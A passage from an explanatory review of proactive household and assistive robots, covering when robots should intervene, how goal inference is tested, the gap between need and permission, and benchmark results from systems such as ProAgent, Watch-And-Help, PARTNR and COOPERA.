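Suppose a robot checks whether somebody needs help once a minute over an eight-hour day, and somebody does at four of those 480 checks. If it notices 90% of real needs and raises a false alarm at 5% of the other checks, it will step in about 27 times. Fewer than four of those interventions, or about 13%, will be useful, far below the 67% at which fetching beat waiting. To reach 67%, the robot would have to cut its false alarm rate to about 0.4%.

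*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents ProAgent, a system that uses separate models to decide when to respond and how. A small timing model receives new observations every 200 milliseconds and chooses whether to respond or stay silent. It was trained on about 224,000 video sequences, including many in which silence was correct. A larger model follows the same scene and, when the timing model triggers it, decides whom to speak to or which of the robot's functions to use. The system keeps observing while it responds.

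The researchers tested it on 60 cases with Reachy Mini, a small robot. The robot knew its general responsibilities but not what would happen. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average timing error in seconds, whether early or late. The second is the share of required steps the robot completed correctly, where 1 is perfect.

| System | Guidance during an activity | Warnings | Responding to people's needs |
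|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 1.3 s, 0.91 | 1.3 s, 0.89 | 2.0 s, 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 | 5.5 s, 0.82 | 1.6 s, 0.83 | 9.2 s, 0.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.6 s, 0.76 | 4.1 s, 0.71 | 11.1 s, 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5VL 27B | 11.2 s, 0.75 | 2.4 s, 0.72 | 9.0 s, 0.62 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.3 s, 0.48 | 21.4 s, 0.33 | 10.1 s, 0.19 |

ProAgent was best in every column, although each column has only 20 cases. Part of its lead probably comes from speed. In a related test on video, the general-purpose models that ran on remote servers took 15 to 20 seconds to produce their first words, while ProAgent took about one. When the researchers told the models what to watch for and removed the time pressure, ProAgent's timing model did worse than Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It responded within two seconds of the right moment in 57% of 250 cases, compared with 72% to 80% for the other three. Two-thirds of its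 errors in this test came from responding too early.

Speed doesn't explain everything, because ProAgent also did much better than the same system with an untrained timing model, which was just as fast.

The system performed worse when given a broad role than when given a definite request. Yang and colleagues tested it on 200 videos, giving it either a question, such as what a white car is doing, or only a role, such as a driving assistant who watches the traffic. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed moments and unnecessary responses, fell from 42% with a question to 33% with a role. That 33% is only slightly better than the 32% of an earlier system, LiveStar, though LiveStar made over 40 times as many unnecessary responses.

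With a broad role, ProAgent gave 0.18 unnecessary responses a minute, or about 11 an hour. Some of these may have been welcome, since the annotators hadn't marked every useful moment. But even if half were, few people would keep a robot that interrupted them needlessly about five times an hour.

### Waiting for an event to finish

A robot can avoid some false alarms by considering whether to act only when something has just changed. The robot arm in *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning*, from March 2026, watches a person arrange number blocks on a table. When the person stops moving, a vision-language model compares the last steady picture from before the movement with the first steady one after it, infers what the person is trying to do, and decides whether to act or wait. If the person has laid out "2 + 3 =", the arm adds the 5.

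The correct block was available in 20 of the 40 trials. In the other 20 it wasn't, so the arm should have waited. The table shows the success rates for this system and three variants.

| What the model received | Help was possible | The arm should wait |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from before and after the change | 95% | 60% |
| Only the picture from after it | 60% | 25% |
| Short clips at regular intervals | 65% | 35% |
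| The later picture and an instruction to complete the sum | 95% | 40% |

Showing the model what had changed worked as well as giving it an instruction when the arm could help, and better when it couldn't. The instruction to complete the sum seems to have made the model less likely to give up. The best version still acted in 8 of the 20 trials where it should have waited. Seven of these errors occurred when the evidence was ambiguous. In those cases, the model typically inferred that the person was tidying up and proposed moving blocks the person had just put down.

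The arm waits for an event to finish before it responds. This suits turn-taking tasks, in which each finished move is the cue for the next, but not warnings, which would come too late to prevent problems such as a pan boiling over.

### Helping without copying the person's next step

Most of the methods in earlier sections predict what a person is about to do. *ProAct* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that doing the predicted action first is often the wrong way for a robot to help. If a man has just lifted a full bag out of the bin, his next step is to tie it, and a robot that reaches in to tie it gets in his way. The robot would be more useful if it fetched a new bag, which he doesn't yet intend to do but will have to do soon.

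The system uses a graph of each task that shows which steps must come before others and which can be done in parallel. It chooses the currently possible step that least mixes the robot's work with the person's. Suppose the man has done two steps with the old bag. If the robot ties that bag, that strand of work has two human steps and one robot step, and the mixing score (an entropy) is 0.92. If the robot fetches a new bag instead, only one of them works on each strand and the score is 0.

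On videos from the benchmark, the system chose actions on a separate strand of the task 19% of the time, compared with 4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the general-purpose models tested, all of which are now old. Poor recognition limited all the systems, and even the best version of this one correctly identified the current step only 20% of the time. When the researchers simulated whole tasks and supplied the correct steps, the system saved the person about 10 steps per task, compared with about 6 for language models, but a simple greedy rule saved exactly as many as the system did. The mixing score therefore kept the two partners out of each other's way but didn't shorten the work any more than the greedy rule did. A study with real robots is needed to test whether people find that more comfortable.

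Zhu and colleagues make the broad claim that a robot's intentions need not match the person's. This is easy to accept in the rubbish bag example, because the robot departs from the man's plan but still serves his goal. An assistance game also allows this, since the robot's objective is the person's reward rather than the person's next step. The claim is more controversial when the robot pursues something that the person isn't pursuing. The benchmark includes robots that notice a messy desk while nobody is around, and others that watch for dangerous behaviour. Zhu and colleagues also mention people whose intentions rest on false beliefs, where correcting the belief may be better than working around it. They recommend that a person confirm any intervention with serious consequences.

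### A need is not a permission

A robot can be 99% sure that a man would like his post opened, and be right, but still lack permission to open it. The probability measures how likely he is to benefit. Permission depends on who he is to the robot, whose post it is and what he has agreed to, and the fetch, ask or wait calculation includes none of these. Adding them as a larger penalty for mistakes wouldn't solve the problem, because a sufficiently confident robot would still open the post.

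Yang and colleagues explicitly distinguish what a robot can do from what it is permitted to do. In their framework, the robot starts with a statement of its role, permissions and limits, and chooses only among responses within them. The software that carries out the model's commands can refuse an otherwise valid command for lack of permission. The researchers add that guesses about a person's characteristics don't count as permission. If someone withdraws consent, the robot's behaviour should change even though it could still do the task.

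One recorded case shows how little a robot needs to assume before responding. A person sits down and holds their lower leg, and the robot comes over and stays nearby. The gesture is a reason to check on the person, but not to touch the leg or call an ambulance, and the robot's next step should depend on the person's answer. In another case, a person is about to leave without their phone. The robot only needs to remind them, and they pick it up themselves.

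A builder could sort the robot's actions into those it may take freely, those it must announce first, those it must ask about and those it must never take, and let people in the household change these categories. The robot would then use its posterior to choose only among the actions they allow. If the man with the shelf says "leave my tools alone", the robot should ask before handling screwdrivers until he says otherwise, even though it is 95% confident that he wants the screwdriver.

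A robot needs some exceptions for emergencies, such as a hob left on under an empty pan, and the owner should agree to those in advance too. Shared homes are harder, because a guest or a child may need help that only somebody else can authorise. The studies above don't test how a robot should handle that.

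## Testing whether the inference is right

Permissions limit the harm a wrong guess can do, but someone who has to approve a robot for real homes also needs to know how good its guesses are. A single score isn't enough, because a robot can guess well and still help badly. Five measures are worth keeping apart:

- *Accuracy on the true goal* is how often the robot's top guess is what the person wanted, at the moment when the robot has to decide whether to act.
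- *Calibration* is how closely the robot's confidence matches how often it is right.
- *Time or effort saved* compares the person with the robot's help to the same person working alone.
- *Unwanted interventions* include help with the right goal that the person would rather not have had, so the tester has to ask people about them.
- *Transfer* is how well the other four hold up in new rooms and with new people.

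Suppose two robots each help someone lay the table on 100 evenings. The eager robot acts every evening, but so late that a correct guess saves only 5 seconds. The selective robot acts only on the 50 evenings when it is most confident, but early enough that a correct guess saves 20 seconds. With either robot, acting on a wrong guess wastes 60 seconds.

| Measure | Eager robot | Selective robot |
|---|---|---|
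| Accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Confidence | 99% every evening | 96% on 50 evenings (right on 48), 44% on the rest (right on 22) |
| Average time saved | −1.5 seconds | 8.4 seconds |
| Interventions on a wrong guess | 10 | 2 |
| Accuracy in a new home | 88% | 40% |

The eager robot is more accurate than the selective one, but it slows people down. The selective robot is perfectly calibrated and much more useful, but only in the home where it learned.

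Real systems can also score much better on one measure than on another. *Pro²Assist* (2026) reports that a fast video model scored 68.4% on one accuracy measure but only 32.6% on recognising the steps of a task and 33.0% on timing. *HRIBench* (2026) measures how well a robot identifies a person's intention separately from its timing, safety and recovery from errors, and finds that current robot policies do especially badly when a person intervenes.

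Measuring accuracy also requires knowing the true goal. A tester can assign goals to participants, but then the study doesn't cover goals they choose themselves. Labels written by someone else can be wrong. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025), one scene shows someone drawing a vase, and the labeled goal is to search for pictures of vases and flowers. The people who took the test chose a search for drawing tutorials and scored 0, while a model that chose both scored 0.75. Testers should have people answer the same questions and check any scene where their answers differ from the label.

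### Controls

One test keeps the action the same and changes the room. Suppose a man carries an empty mug to the counter. In one scene the kettle is boiling, which suggests he wants tea. In the other the dishwasher is open, which suggests he wants to put the mug in it. A robot that ignores the room and always answers "tea" is right half the time, but it scores zero if a pair counts only when both answers are right. The leaning blocks in GenEA's comparison with human judgments were such a pair, since they differed only in their angle. An irrelevant change, such as a different tea towel, should not change the robot's answer.

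**Removing one kind of evidence at a time** can mislead if two kinds overlap. Suppose speech and movement each favour the right goal by 9 to 1, and the robot starts with even odds between two goals. With both, it is 99% confident. With only one of them, it is still 90% confident, so each looks unimportant, but without both it is at 50%. The tester should therefore also try each kind alone. A model trained with sound may also fail without it merely because silence is unfamiliar, so retraining the model without sound is a fairer test.

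**A test should include scenes where the right answer is to do nothing.** The best ones contain a tempting reason to act, such as the harmless false beliefs in Zhang and colleagues' *MindHelper*. The proportion of these scenes strongly affects how many of a robot's interventions appear useful. In the earlier example of a robot that checks for needs once a minute, only 13% of interventions were useful, but the figure would be 95% in a test with equal numbers of scenes with and without a need. A tester should therefore count false alarms per hour of ordinary life and report that figure separately.

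**Tests should include scenes where the true goal is not among the robot's candidates.** If the robot has an explicit list of candidate goals, the tester can delete the true one and replay old recordings. The robot passes if it loses confidence, asks or hands back control. A model that guesses the goal directly has no list to edit, so the tester has to stage scenes with unusual goals, such as disinfecting a sponge in the microwave.

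Evaluators can replace the robot's inferred goal with the true one, then with a random one. If the robot helps badly even with the true goal, the problem lies in its planning or movement. If it helps nearly as well with a random goal, the task is a poor test of inference.

### Watch-And-Help

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020), an early benchmark, used several of these controls. An AI helper, Bob, watched a simulated person, Alice, complete a household task once, such as putting two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table. Bob then had to help her reach the same goal in a different apartment. The test goals were combinations that Bob hadn't seen in training, and the researchers held back two apartments for testing.

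The table shows how well Bob's model inferred the goal. Precision is the share of what the model listed that was part of the goal, and recall is the share of the goal that the model listed.

| What the model received | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The scene throughout the demonstration | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Only the final scene | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Alice's actions | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The scene throughout, with two activities mixed | 0.68 | 0.64 |
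| Nothing (chance) | 0.08 | 0.09 |

An observer can infer much of Alice's goal from the final scene and nearly all of it from a complete list of her actions. Goal inference was therefore fairly easy here until she mixed two activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes.

The usual measure of help on this benchmark is

speedup = (steps alone / steps together) − 1

so halving the number of steps is a speedup of 100%. In the mixed tasks, Bob's best planner achieved a speedup of 21%. But the share of tasks finished within the limit of 250 steps fell from 95.4% when Alice worked alone to 88.6%. Someone who read only the speedup would miss this.

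When Bob had a random goal, he often undid Alice's work, and their goals conflicted in 40% of all episodes. When Bob acted at random instead, he sometimes helped, because he opened cupboards that Alice would otherwise have had to search. So a robot can save someone some time without having inferred anything.

### Inferring the goal while helping

A household robot rarely gets to watch the whole task first. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) removed the demonstration, so the helper had to infer the goal while the task was under way. The helper kept up to 20 guesses about the goal, stayed idle until it was confident enough, and put back objects that turned out not to be needed. When it didn't put objects back, it made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment, a rough measure of unwanted intervention. A helper that knew the true goal achieved a speedup of 129%, which is a useful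 upper limit for helpers that have to infer it.

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on this online version. The researchers trained a small language model to propose several goals with probabilities, and rewarded it when those goals made the person's actions likely. This training uses the logic of inverse planning, so nobody has to label the goals.

| Source of the inferred goals | Speedup, simulated person | Speedup, 12 real people |
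|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −2.2% | not tested |
| Small model (Qwen3-4B) before training | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | 23.4% |
| Small model after training | 19.1% | 19.7% |

When the trained model could keep only one guess at a time, its speedup with the simulated person fell to 10.3%. Changing guesses too often also does harm. In a simpler gridworld task, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash saved no time because they changed their guesses so often that the helper kept turning round. Newer versions of these models may change their guesses less often.

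The results with real people are encouraging but imprecise. The standard error for the trained model was 6.3 percentage points, so its true speedup could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 32%. Its difference from Gemini-3-Flash wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show the two are equally good. All these speedups are far below the 2023 helper's 129%, but that helper could see the whole apartment, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

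### The problem with simulated users

Most of these tests use simulated people because testing with real people is slow and expensive, and someone could get hurt. But a simulated person follows its designers' model of how people behave, and the robot often relies on a similar model.

The kitchen calculation shows how a test on simulated people can overstate the robot's accuracy. Suppose the simulated woman makes the better move 88% of the time, exactly as the robot assumes. After she takes two steps towards the tea, the robot is 98% confident and is right 98% of the time, so the test finds perfect calibration. If real people make the better move only 70% of the time, the robot will still be 98% confident after two steps but right only 84% of the time, and running more simulated trials would not reveal the difference.

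Alice, the simulated human, was a planner that used its beliefs about where things were to search for a good but imperfect plan. Puig and colleagues compared it with real people more carefully than most. Six people doing the tasks alone took about as many steps as Alice did. Another 12 worked with three versions of Bob in 90 trials, and the three versions ranked the same as they had with Alice. But when Bob kept putting a wine glass in the dishwasher that was wanted on the table, Alice moved it back again and again, while a real person left the glass until last and finished the task.

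Language models make more varied simulated users, but they introduce their own bias. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models acting as users with 451 real people on 165 tasks for software agents. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did. The study tested conversations rather than household tasks, but a robot that learns from feedback could have the same problem.

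### PARTNR

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark, with 100,000 tasks in 60 simulated houses. The instruction states the overall goal, such as clearing all the dishes from the living room, so the robot only has to infer which part of the task its partner is about to do.

In the automated tests, the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, controlled both the robot and its simulated partner. The pair took 3,295 steps on average, compared with 2,519 for one agent alone. When a single planner controlled both bodies, and so knew both sets of intentions, they needed 2,298. Part of the difference between 3,295 and 2,298 steps comes from not knowing what the partner is doing.

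Chang and colleagues also recruited 129 people. The table's last column shows the share of subtasks the robot did, whether a second person or a language model controlled it.

| Who did the task | Success | Steps | Robot's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | none |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| A person and the large model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| A person and a smaller, fine-tuned model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

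With the smaller model, people did less of the work but took 13% more steps than they would have alone, so time and effort need separate scores.

Tests with a simulated partner were misleading in two ways. First, they made the robot look less successful than it was with people. The large model succeeded in 73% of tasks with a simulated partner, even with perfect perception and movement skills, because the partner, unlike people, couldn't recover from the robot's mistakes. A high success rate with real users may therefore partly reflect their patience in working around those mistakes. Second, the two models took almost the same number of steps with the simulated partner, 3,295 and 3,229. With people, the smaller model needed 19% fewer steps than the large one, probably because it chose its actions 8.6 times as quickly and didn't keep them waiting.

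### COOPERA

The simulated people in both benchmarks have no lasting character for a robot to learn. *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to play ten people, each with a written profile and scores for five personality traits. Each day has 12 one-hour slots. In each slot, the simulated person chooses an intention, such as a morning workout, and breaks it into three or five tasks. The robot watches the first task and has to work out what would help with the others. In the evening, the simulated person gives feedback on the help, which the robot uses to improve for the next day.

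On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unneeded help, the robot reached 0.505 by the last day with one person in one home, but 0.344 when people and homes both changed. Experience with the same person in four homes raised its score in a fifth home from 0.269 to 0.465. Experience with three people raised its score with a fourth person from 0.258 to only 0.343. A test that changes the homes but keeps the same people will therefore make a robot look more adaptable than it is.

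The simulated people and the robot both ran on models from the Llama family. If both models associate six o'clock with laying the table, the robot can guess correctly without learning anything from what it sees. Ma and colleagues replaced the robot's model with one from another family, and its scores fell by 0.018 to 0.077 across the four settings. The replacement was also smaller, so the cause of the drop is unclear. A better test would be to vary the simulated person's model too and check whether each robot does best when the two models come from the same family. Another useful comparison would be a robot that receives only the time of day.

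The scoring of the robot's help also needs checking. Ma and colleagues scored it with a fixed rule and with the language model that played the person, then compared both with eight human judges. The language model's scores differed from the human ones by about 0.08 on average, and the rule's by 0.09 to 0.12. They consider this strong agreement, but in the simplest setting, a robot that learned nothing about people's traits scored only 0.024 less than the full system. Averaging over many episodes reduces random errors, but a consistent bias could easily hide or create a difference that small.

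Checks with six real people gave scores close to the simulated ones, both on five days of recorded intentions (0.322 to 0.498) and in live sessions (0.349 to 0.488). However, a language model broke the recorded intentions into tasks, so the first check was only partly based on real people. In the live sessions, people described a typical week from memory, which probably made them more predictable. A more realistic test would record days as they happen, including days when someone is ill or plans change.

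He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, let the robot ask questions in the same kind of test, again with simulated people. Asking generally improved the help, and the robots that asked most weren't the most efficient. Their measure of efficiency is

clarification utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that is right 80% of the time and asks 0.6 questions per step scores 0.50, while one that is right 60% of the time and asks 0.1 scores 0.55. The formula penalizes every question equally, which He and colleagues acknowledge, and it also gives every mistake the same weight. Another question raises the score only if it increases the expected number of correct steps by more than the robot's current score. For example, a robot scoring 0.6 loses points for asking a question that raises its chance of fetching the right medicine by 50 percentage points. Testers should therefore set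 the penalties for questions and mistakes for each task before comparing robots.
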